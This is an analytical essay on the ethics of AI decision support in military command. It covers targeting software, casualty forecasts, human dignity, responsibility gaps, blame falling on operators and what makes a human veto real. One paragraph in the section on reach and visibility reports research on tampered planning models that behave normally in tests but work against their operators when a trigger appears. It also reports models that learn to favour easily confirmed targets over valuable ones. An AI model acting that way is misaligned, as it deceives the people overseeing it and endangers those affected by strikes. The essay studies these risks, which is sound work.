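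The order under the captain's name is the hardest to question. The sergeant cannot tell whether the captain wrote it, studied it or approved it along with 35 other orders. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, so a sergeant who refuses because of a light in the kitchen takes a serious personal risk on thin evidence. Adding a line that states the order's aim would help a good deal. If the aim were to silence a mortar before a convoy passes, a sergeant who found no mortar would have an obvious reason to stop and call the captain.

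### Soldiers have always obeyed

Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about machines commanding soldiers, but they conclude that it does not look very different, ethically, from command in general. They consider the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if they live under someone's arbitrary power. Machines cannot give and answer reasons, so their power over soldiers seems arbitrary. But soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and armies have long given orders without reasons, so superiors arguably have arbitrary power over soldiers already.

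Obedience alone cannot be the problem with following software. A sergeant who attacks a farmhouse for reasons the captain must keep secret gives up as much choice as one who attacks it because software selected it. But the captain who keeps the reasons secret still knows them. If the sergeant reports a light in the kitchen, that captain can work out whether it matters and change the order if necessary. If the software chose the farmhouse and the captain cannot explain why, nobody can tell the sergeant whether the light matters.

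*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) replies that human decisions under stress have always been opaque. Captains act on hunches and misremember them afterwards, while software can keep a log of the data it used. The article distinguishes such a log from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. A captain can be accountable for an order that nobody can explain, just as for a hunch. Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology similarly argues that, for autonomous weapons, limits set in advance can keep responsibility clear.

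An unexplained origin therefore need not free anyone from blame, but it can leave the sergeant without the information needed to judge. This matters little for a supply route if the software has a good record and the drivers can see the road. It matters much more for an attack, because the captain has to weigh the harm against the advantage and cannot do so without knowing what the advantage is.

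How much explanation to demand from a system is disputed. Giordano and Annett (2026), in *Controlling Command*, recommend authorising systems for combat if they give clear reasons for their actions. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, doubts that transparency is enough and asks whether a system helps people understand the situation and judge it soundly. Pfaff's test suits the farmhouse case better. The captain needs to know what the attack is for and what evidence there is that the enemy is in the house, but not how the model works.

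### How shared data can free junior leaders

The same networks can also give junior leaders more autonomy. A platoon leader who can see where the neighbouring platoons are may be able to move without asking headquarters whether the way is clear. *Mission Command Unfinished Business*, published on the Australian defence site The Forge, traces mission command to the principle of subsidiarity, under which the most local level able to resolve a matter should deal with it. Higher levels help when needed without directing everything, and sharing data is one way they can help.

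Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI can condense reports going up the chain of command and guidance coming down it. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical case in which algorithms suggest where to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the suggestions before issuing their own orders. Both discuss what software could do for junior leaders, which is weaker evidence than a record of its actual use.

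Culbreth explains that junior leaders might need the help because a company commander may have to interpret nearly the same map and video as the brigade, but on one tablet in a basement and without the brigade's 150 staff. He suggests software that hides the drone video from a neighbouring sector until something there, such as enemy armour, threatens the company's mission. The commander could then give more attention to decisions. But whoever sets the filter also decides what the commander will not see, and a filter tuned to enemy armour might leave out a column of refugees.

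Culbreth also wants the software's permissions to match the level of control the army intends. For example, a brigade could send a platoon the aim and any warnings, but would need the company commander's agreement to send a route. An exercise could test whether this makes a difference. Some platoons would receive shared data and an aim, and others a full set of instructions. Both versions would contain the same planted mistake, such as choosing a target building where a family lives. If the platoons with full instructions paused to ask questions less often, that would be the first direct evidence for Klaus's doubtful third step. The testers could then cut the network and see which platoons could still carry on.

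## Human dignity and the calculation of losses

Before a brigade sends a platoon an order, planning software may have estimated how many of the platoon's soldiers will die. Klaus objects to such forecasts on grounds of human dignity, and the objection would stand even if the platoon leader could choose the entire route. Human dignity here means the standing of a person whom others may not treat merely as a means or a quantity. A captain who sends a squad to hold a bridge uses the squad as a means, and a cook who orders 600 meals treats soldiers as a quantity, but neither wrongs anyone. If the bridge lost its value and the captain left the squad under fire because nobody thought the soldiers worth a radio call, the captain would wrong them.

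Philosophers disagree about where this standing comes from. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, compares several accounts. Immanuel Kant traced dignity to people's capacity to govern themselves by reason. Jeremy Waldron treats it as a rank, and thinks modern societies try to give everyone the respect once reserved for nobles. Martha Nussbaum lists what a dignified life requires, including safety from violence and an emotional life not blighted by fear. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, links dignity to basic rights, including the right not to be severely humiliated or used merely as a means to other people's ends. *Dignity, Ubuntu, Humanity and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) debate* starts from ubuntu, an African idea of shared humanity.

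These accounts can lead to different judgments of the same case. Suppose software wrongly rates a shopkeeper as a probable militant, an officer corrects the mistake, and the shopkeeper never finds out. A follower of Kant might say that the rating had already treated him as an object, but it is hard to name anything on Nussbaum's or Birnbacher's list that he has lost. If he hears about the rating and stops sleeping at home, he has lost something on both lists.

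Some critics find the concept of dignity too vague to use, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has called it "squishy". People say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, but also that nobody can take a person's dignity away. Sharkey notes that philosophers resolve this contradiction by separating a standing that everyone always has from the respect and self-respect that cruelty can destroy. A planner who treats a soldier as a number fails to honour the soldier's standing but does not take it away.

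Three groups have different grounds for complaint. A force's own soldiers appear in forecasts of its losses, although their army wants them to live. Civilians and enemies appear in damage estimates, and software may also score each of them as a possible target. The law allows a force to kill enemy fighters, so those fighters can object only to how it decides to kill them. Operators who approve the software's proposals may become instruments of a process they cannot judge.

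### The argument from calculated losses

Klaus gives the argument about soldiers in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Soldiers accept the risk of death under commanders who weigh their lives.
2. Software that outputs expected losses does not weigh those lives.
3. A commander who adopts the output has not weighed them either.
4. The soldiers therefore face death on terms they never accepted, which wrongs them even if the plan is a good one.

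Conscripts may never have agreed to a bargain, and civilians certainly have not. The argument can cover both groups if its premise is instead that commanders owe consideration to anyone whose life they knowingly risk. Software may subtract points for each death, but it has nothing at stake, and few people would dispute that it does not weigh lives.

The claim about the commander is much less secure, because "adopting the output" can mean accepting the software's forecasts or following its ranking of options. The claim is true only of a commander who follows the ranking without weighing the options. Suppose software forecasts 12 deaths if a colonel attacks a bridge at dawn and four if the colonel waits until the following night. A colonel who accepts both forecasts still has to decide whether holding the bridge a day earlier is worth eight lives. But a colonel who orders the dawn attack only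 because the software ranked it first has left that decision to whoever wrote the scoring formula.

Refusing to look at a casualty forecast would not show soldiers more respect, because a colonel who ordered an attack without asking how many of them might die would give less weight to their lives than one who studied the figures.

A total of expected deaths can hide facts that matter when weighing lives, such as how the risk is shared. Suppose one plan exposes 600 soldiers to a 1 percent risk of death each, so the expected number of deaths is six. Another leaves ten soldiers behind as a rearguard with a 50 percent risk each, so the expected number is five. Software that minimises expected deaths will choose the rearguard. A commander might choose it too, but should first ask whether anyone has volunteered and whether a helicopter could go back for the rearguard. Designers could help by making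 the software show the highest risk to any one soldier beside the total.

### Damage estimates and triage

The US method of collateral damage estimation is older than Maven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out its five levels in a 2012 instruction. Analysts first check whether civilian buildings lie within range of a weapon's effects, and then whether a different weapon or fuse would spare them. They estimate casualties only at the last level, using tables of how many people usually occupy a type of building by day and by night.

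Suppose a table estimates that a workshop holds 20 people by day and two at night, so the commander strikes at night. The table records the workers only as numbers, but the analysts counted them because their deaths matter, and the count may save 18 of them. Counting people in this way does not seem to insult them.

The same calculation looks worse when a force uses it to check whether the expected deaths fall within a permitted number. Under the reported Israeli limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, an officer who expects 14 may stop looking for a way to kill fewer. The officer's estimate could be as accurate as the one that prompts the commander in the workshop case to protect people.

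Medical triage also sorts people by numbers. After a train crash, a paramedic may check each passenger's breathing and pulse and, to save two of them, leave a third who is almost certain to die. Few people think this violates the dying passenger's dignity. Before the crash, every passenger had reason to want a system that would save as many of them as possible. The paramedic is also looking at the passenger and can change the decision if the passenger improves.

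Soldiers are in a similar position to the passengers if a forecast helps their commander choose plans that kill fewer of them. Civilians near a target benefit from the calculation only when it leads to a less harmful attack or to none. An enemy whom software scores for attack does not benefit. Triage is therefore a much stronger argument for forecasting a force's own losses than for scoring people as targets.

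In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The judges held that the state would be treating innocent passengers as mere objects to save others, even if the passengers were likely to die anyway. The ruling concerned hijackings outside war. Applied to war, its reasoning might forbid many attacks that the law of armed conflict now permits, whether or not anyone used a computer to plan them.

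### What AI adds

Klaus's concern is that AI will take commanders further from the human side of war and obscure the moral significance of their choices.

AI makes it practical to score individuals on a large scale. A damage table shows that about 20 people are probably in a workshop, whereas Lavender reportedly rated people one by one. AI can also combine the casualty forecast with the ranking, so that a commander never has to consider how many lives a day's delay is worth. An officer can read a printed table and object that the workshop closes on Fridays, but a model trained on past battles may forecast 12 deaths with no stated reason that anyone could dispute.

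Designers can avoid some of this. Planning software could show the records behind its forecast and present the dawn and night attacks without ranking them. The colonel would then have to make the same choice as someone working from tables, but with better information. It is harder to redesign software whose purpose is to score people for attack.

### Renic and Schwarz on systematic killing

Supporters of autonomous weapons often argue that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage or fear, which machines do not feel. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reply that people have also killed on a huge scale without passion. They are concerned with "intensified systematization", meaning violence in which calculation, classification and optimisation come before everything else. They accept that armies need systems and that the laws of war themselves standardise conduct.

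They argue that such violence degrades its targets by putting people into fixed categories and suppressing differences that might show someone should not die. In the Second Boer War, British commanders measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the US command's demand for a high body count encouraged soldiers to treat anyone in ordinary local clothes as a potential enemy. An intelligence source said that analysts in the later US drone programme stopped using a target's name and referred to a "selector" instead.

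Renic and Schwarz argue that AI-assisted targeting also degrades the people who do the killing. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that weaken moral restraint. Authorisation lets people set aside their own standards because a legitimate authority has approved the violence. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people have few occasions to raise moral questions. Dehumanisation removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can take the authority's place, because operators defer to a process that they don't understand and that seems superior to them.

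On one view, the affront to dignity lies in how a force selects its targets. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous weapon may fire identical missiles and cause identical wounds, but on this view people deserve not to be hunted by a system that cannot properly assess and weigh their moral worth.

Most of the article is about autonomous weapons, but in all its historical cases, people approved the killing. Those cases are therefore at least as relevant to decision support as to autonomous weapons. Renic and Schwarz explicitly deny that AI targeting is morally equivalent to genocide, so pointing out that the two differ does not refute their argument.

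A better objection is that they chose episodes in which systematic killing went badly wrong. No-strike lists are also systematic, and they protect people. To show that calculation itself erodes restraint, researchers would have to compare similar campaigns that relied on it to different degrees. Vietnam may show mainly that an army should not reward units for high body counts. The claim that operators defer to the computer also conflicts with *Black Box Warfare*, which reports that Israeli personnel tended to distrust the software. Even so, approval can become routine for someone who doubts the software.

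In an undated interview with *Tank*, Elke Schwarz said that AI-enabled weapons had led to "a greater tolerance for violence". This is an informed opinion, and testing it would require records of how many civilian deaths commanders accepted before and after they adopted AI.

### The objection to autonomous weapons

The best-known dignity argument in this field is about machines that kill without a person's approval. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, argues that no level of accuracy would make such machines acceptable. Applying the law of war requires interpreting rules in unfamiliar situations and considering the lives at stake, which he thinks only a person can do. He compares this to due process, which he describes as essentially a right to question a rule and its application.

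In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) likewise opposes full autonomy, even for weapons that could comply with the law. As Sharkey summarises his view, a machine reduces its target to an object, and the target cannot appeal to an enemy's humanity. Heyns thinks the people in whose name the machine kills lose dignity too, because they give up the chance to make a moral decision.

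A soldier under artillery fire cannot appeal to anyone's humanity either, which is an obvious difficulty for the dignity objection to autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins observe in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a person or a machine kills a combatant. Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that simply asserting that these weapons threaten dignity begs the question.

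Birnbacher is the most prominent critic of the dignity argument. According to Sharkey, he thinks campaigners stretch the concept of dignity to cover all of morality, and apply it to humanity as a species when it belongs to individuals. He accepts that autonomous weapons could violate civilians' dignity by making them live in dread, but says missiles and drones could do the same. Sharkey thinks autonomous weapons offend dignity, but does not think they are unique in this. She supports a ban and advises campaigners to rely more on arguments about what machines cannot do, such as recognise that insurgents are burying their dead.

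Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, prefer to put dignity first, because campaigners who object only that machines cannot tell civilians from fighters will have no objection left once machines can. In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow finds the case that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves weaker than some critics have claimed, but strong enough to justify a prohibition.

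### When a person approves each strike

According to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, Heyns distinguished autonomous weapons from drones when he presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, saying that drones still have a "human in the loop" who decides to use lethal force. If having a human make that decision is enough, his objection does not apply to decision-support systems. But he also said that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, and a person can approve a strike without deliberating.

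Asaro is stricter about human approval, which he considers necessary but insufficient because the person also needs training, good information, time to deliberate and responsibility for the result. Someone who presses a button to confirm a stream of targets "may be no better than an automaton". He does not object to software that distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers can, as long as it advises them. By his standard, the dignity objection applies to only some uses of decision support.

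One way to test whether a review considers someone as an individual is to ask whether any fact about him could have changed the outcome. Suppose software lists a man who left an armed group a year ago. A reviewer who looks into his recent activities might find this out and remove him. If the reviewer only confirms that the target is male, as officers reportedly did in Gaza, nothing the man has done in the past year could save him. The same objection applies when the software has identified a man correctly, because nobody would have noticed if he had been about to surrender.

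On Birnbacher's account, an officer's approval makes less difference. People who know that software is rating their calls and contacts may be afraid to phone a cousin, however carefully the officer reviews each name. Their fear depends on what they believe about the system and how often strikes follow.

### Operators as instruments

Renic and Schwarz begin with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who felt immense guilt over his fairly minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima. The philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him that people could now be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they could not imagine. An officer who approves hundreds of names may be in a similar position.

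Soldiers have always contributed to attacks they could not judge, such as when a gunner loads a shell, usually knowing nothing about the target. But an officer who approves a target nomination, unlike the gunner, is vouching for it. If the officer has 20 seconds and no access to the evidence, the army is using the officer's name to make the strike look considered. The officer may later be blamed, or feel guilty, for a judgement that the army never gave them a chance to make.

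This can wrong the officer even if the target was lawful and the officer volunteered for the job. It could infringe one of the rights on Birnbacher's list, the right to a minimum of freedom in action and decision. Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that removing people from the decision would spare them moral injury, which is lasting distress at having done or allowed something wrong. But an army could also spare the officer by providing the evidence, more time and real authority to refuse, and this would protect the potential target too.

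### If calculation saves lives

Defenders of calculation can also appeal to respect for persons. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite Larry Lewis's finding that misidentification by people caused almost half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. If software could have prevented some of those mistakes, a commander who refused to use it would have put an idea of dignity ahead of the people it was supposed to protect. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* adds that precise weapons might better respect dignity if they spared people a slow and degrading death.

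The reply is strong when everyone at risk becomes safer. Suppose commanders would kill 40 of a town's 10,000 residents if they planned without software, and 25 if they planned with it. The table compares two ways those 25 deaths might be distributed.

| | Residents | Expected deaths without software | With software, risk shared equally | With software, risk shared unequally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
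| Minority | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 36 | 22.5 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

If the software lowers everyone's risk equally, from 0.4 to 0.25 percent, no resident has reason to want the commander to refuse it. This assumes that the force does not use the software to carry out more attacks.

If the risk is unequal, the software still prevents 15 deaths overall, but the minority's risk rises from 0.4 to 1.5 percent. A commander who looks only at the total will see the same improvement in both cases. Members of the minority could fairly complain that the commander had made other people safer at their expense, and pointing out that fewer people had died would not answer that complaint.

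## How the risks differ from those of autonomous weapons

Software that labels targets can shift risk onto a minority whether a munition acts on the labels directly or an officer approves each attack first. But the two arrangements differ in how many wrong labels people catch and in who is responsible for those they miss. *Stop Saying "AI"* recommends judging each use of AI separately, because intelligence processing, target nomination and autonomous weapons raise different problems.

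### One classifier, three uses

Suppose a district contains 100 missile launchers and 1,000 harmless trucks. An army's image classifier correctly labels 90 of the launchers, but it also labels 20 of the trucks as launchers. The army now has a list of 110 vehicles, 20 of which are harmless trucks.

The army could put the classifier into loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. Nobody approves the target after launch, so these are autonomous weapons. If the army launches ten and each attacks the first vehicle it labels a launcher, about two will hit harmless trucks.

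The same classifier could instead nominate all 110 vehicles for an officer to approve or reject. At 20 seconds each, the officer would finish the list in about 37 minutes. If the officer caught five of the 20 mistakes and approved everything else, the army would attack 15 harmless trucks.

Staff who had a whole day could compare the 110 labels with older pictures and ask nearby units who uses the compounds. If they caught 18 of the mistakes, the army would still attack two harmless trucks.

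| | Munition with no further approval | Approval in 20 seconds | Staff with a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles attacked | 10 | 105 | 92 |
| Harmless trucks among them | About 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Share of attacks that are mistakes | 18% | 14% | 2% |
| Who makes the last choice | The officer who launches, before anyone knows the target | The approving officer | The commander |
| Main safeguard | Limits on area, time and number of munitions | One look at one picture | Other sources, and time to consult them |
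| Skills in use | Choosing where and when to launch | Spotting an odd picture quickly | Reading imagery, comparing sources, questioning plans |

The classifier makes the same mistake about the drilling rig in every column. With the 20-second check, each attack is slightly less likely to be a mistake than an attack by a munition, but there are about eight times as many mistaken attacks because the army can act on nearly the whole list. The comparison would change if the army launched 110 munitions, which could hit all 20 harmless trucks. It also leaves out the launchers that would move or fire during the day spent deliberating.

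Suppose the army destroys the rig and kills its crew. If an autonomous munition selected the target, an inquiry would ask why an officer launched it in a district with drilling rigs and who had approved the weapon for use there. If an officer approved the strike in 20 seconds, the inquiry would find that officer's name on the approval. If a staff had all day to review the target, the inquiry could fairly ask why nobody telephoned the drilling company. The staff would deserve more blame than the hurried officer for the same mistake by the same software.

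### Reach and visibility

A faulty classifier affects every autonomous munition that carries it, but each munition can attack only once, within its range and flying time. An error in a decision-support system can affect a wider range of decisions. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that both kinds of system affect the human role, and that a key difference is how much of the targeting process each one covers. If a decision-support system wrongly labels a truck as a launcher on a shared map, commanders may move drones away from another valley and send a platoon down a different road, even if nobody attacks the truck.

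Deliberate tampering may also be harder to notice in decision support than in autonomous weapons. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that behave normally in tests but work against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Soldiers would know at once if a tampered munition attacked their own side, but a tampered planning system could rank a few targets slightly too high for weeks without anyone noticing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of a fault that can arise without enemy interference, in which a model learns to favour targets that are easy to confirm over more valuable ones. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments, but the paper cites no strike that resulted from one.

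An autonomous weapon is an object that inspectors can examine and governments can ban. The essay in War on the Rocks argues that a judgement that is part of a process is much harder to regulate. Even with weapons, the philosopher Thomas Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, there is no easy way to determine after a strike whether a person approved a loitering munition's target. A United Nations report said that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but the manufacturer denied that the drones could do this.

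Outsiders can see even less of decision support than of autonomous weapons, because the commander's name is on the order whether or not software influenced it. Decision support can also hide the causes of a mistake from the military itself. After a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, a review reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, according to War on the Rocks. If a model had ranked the target first for reasons nobody could trace, the reviewers might have learned only that people had relied on it.

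### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely and have suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the user. The user is responsible if a candle burns down a house during normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user could have expected that.

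This division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from its own pictures which ground it can cross, and then drives into a hole. No operator steered it there, and the programmer may have written a sound learning method. The rover's behaviour depended partly on what it had encountered on Mars, which neither the operator nor the programmer could predict or control. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible.

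In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. He holds that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, since the dead soldiers' relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He argues that no one can answer for the deaths in this case. The programmers may have warned buyers about the risk, and they cannot control a machine that makes its own choices. The commanding officer did not choose the target either. The machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot suffer, and so cannot be punished.

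Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too immature to be responsible themselves. An army that deploys these weapons must therefore either hold no one responsible for the deaths they cause or punish an officer for something the officer could not control. Sparrow concludes that deploying them would be unethical.

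This argument is strongest against machines that do not yet exist. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of his time were comparable to long-range artillery, whose users accept the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. The same seems true of a munition that mistakes a drilling rig for a launcher. It has no purposes of its own, and an officer who launches it over a district full of drilling rigs has taken a risk that an inquiry can assess. If the developers stopped training the classifier before the war, it will not have learned anything in the field, although its errors may still be hard to predict.

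Other philosophers try to fill the responsibility gap or deny that it matters. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, under which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machines do. This might make that person careful about what to deploy. Grieving relatives would know who was responsible, but they would not get much of an explanation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

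*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) relays a distinction by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci between cases where nobody deserves blame, cases where nobody can explain what happened, and cases where nobody was in a position to prevent the harm. A general's advance promise addresses only the first. After the strike on the school in Minab, secrecy was enough to leave the public without an official explanation for months, and no autonomous weapon was needed.

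*Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), from the legal news site JURIST, contends that the law has not yet settled who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person. Decision support seems to avoid this problem entirely, because the log always names a person who approved the attack and can answer for it.

Being able to name the person who decided is not enough to meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility, however. The officer with 20 seconds to decide does not know that the truck is a drilling rig and may have no practical way to find out. Sparrow raised this problem in 2007 with the example of a fighter pilot whose display turns radar data into icons marking each aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision to shoot but relies on the computer to tell friend from foe, so it is still unclear who is responsible for that identification.

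Matthias doubted that human checking could ever be a general solution. He wrote that if an expert were available to verify every diagnosis by a cancer-detecting machine, nobody would need the machine. This is too pessimistic about tasks where checking is much easier than finding. An analyst who could never search millions of hours of drone video may need only a minute to see that one truck carries a drill. Matthias's objection is stronger when software scores people as suspected militants, because confirming that one man belongs to an armed group can take as much work as finding him did.

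### Blame for the person at the screen

If the approving officer could not have known better, the responsibility gap remains, but the public may think it has closed. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this kind of misplaced blame after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

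One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. The angle between its wings and the oncoming air soon became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

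In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in safety features, which could have braked for her, were switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Soon afterwards, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that he could not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Operators do not always get the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to technicians that it had delivered none. Blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and investigators had worked on the case for months before it became widely known.

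An officer who approves a target is more like the pilots than the technicians, because the officer has some evidence of the mistake. If the picture faintly shows a drill, critics can enlarge it afterwards and ask how anyone missed it, even though the officer had 20 seconds and 109 other pictures to review. Simpson imagines a more extreme case, in which a sailor must hold down a button while a ship's gun destroys 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds, or one every five milliseconds. He calls this arrangement exploitative and notes that it could suit a military, which could hold the sailor liable and avoid responsibility itself.

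Software that blocks unsafe options can prevent accidents, but it also weakens the link between a human supervisor's decision and the result. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervising a system had six possible ways to resolve a dangerous situation. For some of them, an AI had blocked all but four, two or one of the options as unsafe. In the extreme case, the supervisor is there only to be a scapegoat. A commander who must either go ahead with an approved strike or anger a superior is not much better off.

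Elish chose her cases to illustrate the idea and was writing mainly about how Americans perceive blame, so the cases do not show how often the wrong person is blamed. Public accounts of the Minab strike have mostly pointed to old data, haste and staff cuts, not to an individual officer. Some operators do deserve a good deal of blame, such as an officer who had ten minutes and a clear video but approved a strike without watching it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests logging what the operator could see when approving a strike, as well as the decision itself, which would help an inquiry distinguish such an officer from one who had no real chance to check.

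### Advice that nobody can follow

Giving commanders more time would not help if the advice were valuable because it was beyond their understanding. Simpson develops this argument from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Expert commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, and AlphaGo calculated that a human player would have made it one time in 10,000. The move proved crucial. Simpson calls the quality it showed "unpredictable brilliance".

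Military decision-support software may recommend plans whose point commanders cannot see. Suppose a system recommends sending a tank into a town, where commanders would normally send infantry because tanks are vulnerable in narrow streets. The system may have calculated that few enemy soldiers are in the town and that a tank could reach a crucial bridge before more arrive, or it may be wrong. A commander who accepts the plan risks the crew's lives on something she would have thought reckless if a captain had proposed it. But if she rejects every plan whose point she cannot see, she gives up advice that could surprise the enemy and win the battle.

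In Simpson's example, the plan contradicts what she knows about tactics, so he argues that she can judge it only by the system's general reliability. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who tested and approved the system. As long as she uses it as directed, she therefore deserves neither blame if the plan fails nor praise if it works. He extends this conclusion to ordinary recommendations. Responsibility moves to the institutions that authorise and regulate the software, much as it does with autonomous weapons. If those institutions took a justified risk, there may be nobody to blame.

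Simpson considers an objection based on medicine, where a patient may reasonably refuse a treatment that nobody can explain, even if it offers the best chance of recovery. He replies that patients are entitled to take that risk with their own lives, but a commander would be taking it with other people's. He thinks commanders have a duty to follow the software's plans if the military knows that those plans achieve more at less risk to soldiers and civilians.

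The argument's weak point is its claim that a commander can judge a recommendation only by the system's general reliability. Suppose a system makes 900 ordinary recommendations, of which 855 are good, and 100 surprising ones, of which 45 are good. It is right 90 percent of the time overall, but a commander who trusts it at that rate will follow surprising advice that is wrong 55 percent of the time. Testers could report the two rates separately. Even those rates would be uncertain, because, as Simpson rightly warns, a real enemy adapts in ways an exercise cannot reproduce.

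The commander can also check facts without following the whole calculation, for example by sending a drone to see whether enemy infantry are in the town. Commanders can usually learn more by looking, unlike Go players, who already see every stone on the board.

The argument also applies much better to moving one's own forces than to choosing targets. An attack may be lawful even if nobody understands why a tank went down an unexpected street. But a commander who orders a strike on a house needs grounds for believing that it is a military objective, and the fact that the software usually performs very well does not provide them. Commanders have more reason to ask for evidence when a target nomination is surprising.

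### Does decision support matter more?

Klaus suggests that decision-support systems could have an even bigger impact than autonomous weapons, because they can shape how commanders use both those weapons and human fighters. He also thinks their influence could be subtler. According to Opinio Juris' *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), United Nations discussions have concentrated on autonomous weapons and left decision support aside, partly because a human in theory still decides.

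Klaus's reason is convincing as a point about reach, because one error in decision support can affect many weapons and units. Suppose planning software wrongly shows a village as empty, and a staff sends ten loitering munitions to hunt for launchers there, orders an artillery battery to shell the road and sends a platoon to search the village afterwards. Villagers could die even if the munitions' classifier were excellent. American officials credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in the war with Iran, and no comparable public figure exists for autonomous weapons.

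Wider reach does not necessarily mean more harm, though, because software that influences every attack can also prevent mistakes in all of them, and people have more chances to correct a map than a munition in flight. The balance could also shift if autonomous weapons become more common. Sparrow predicted that armies would remove human approval from weapons because battles were getting faster and enemies could jam the radio link to an operator. An army with 100,000 cheap autonomous drones could make far more unreviewed attacks than one with ten loitering munitions. Klaus offers his claim as a possibility, and it fits present practice but does not settle which technology will do more harm.

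The main reply to Klaus is that a human veto makes a decisive moral difference, however far the software's influence extends. In Sparrow's example, a person watching the soldiers lay down their weapons could have called off the bombing, even if no rule written before the flight had anticipated the scene. A person with a veto can also respond to reasons unrelated to the classifier's accuracy, such as a ceasefire agreed an hour ago. This ability matters even to someone who rejects the objection that killing by machine offends human dignity.

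### When a veto is real

The reply works only if the person could actually have stopped the attack for a good reason. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, criticises the assumption that the mere presence of a human who authorises an attack is the central safeguard. Like meaningful human control, a real veto over the strike on the drilling rig requires evidence, time, skill and the authority to refuse. It also requires the following:

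- The attack does not go ahead unless the officer approves it.
- The evidence includes something other than the classifier's label and records derived from it.
- The officer can refuse, or ask for another look, without being punished for it.
- Refusing is a tolerable option, which it is not if the ship will sink unless the gun fires.

An officer can meet these conditions and still make a mistake. The conditions require the officer to be able to find out that the classifier is wrong, but not to understand how it works.

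An officer who launches a loitering munition can veto the launch but not the munition's attack on a particular target. That control may be enough at sea, if the munition recognises only warships and no other vessels are within its range. Armies have long accepted automated air defences on similar grounds, because people set narrow limits for them in advance. Control over the launch alone is not enough in a district where harmless trucks outnumber launchers ten to one.

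With 20 seconds for each picture, the officer has a real veto over only some targets. The officer would immediately see that a school bus had been mislabelled as a launcher, but would not catch the same mistake with a drilling rig at dusk. An army could therefore let officers approve clear cases quickly and hold back the doubtful ones, provided it used something other than the classifier's own confidence to identify them.

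Having a day to deliberate does not guarantee that staff will stop a mistaken strike. If every source they consult repeats the same outdated database entry, as the main American database reportedly did for the school in Minab, they can spend the day confirming the error. An officer with 20 seconds and a picture taken that morning might have a better chance of stopping the strike.

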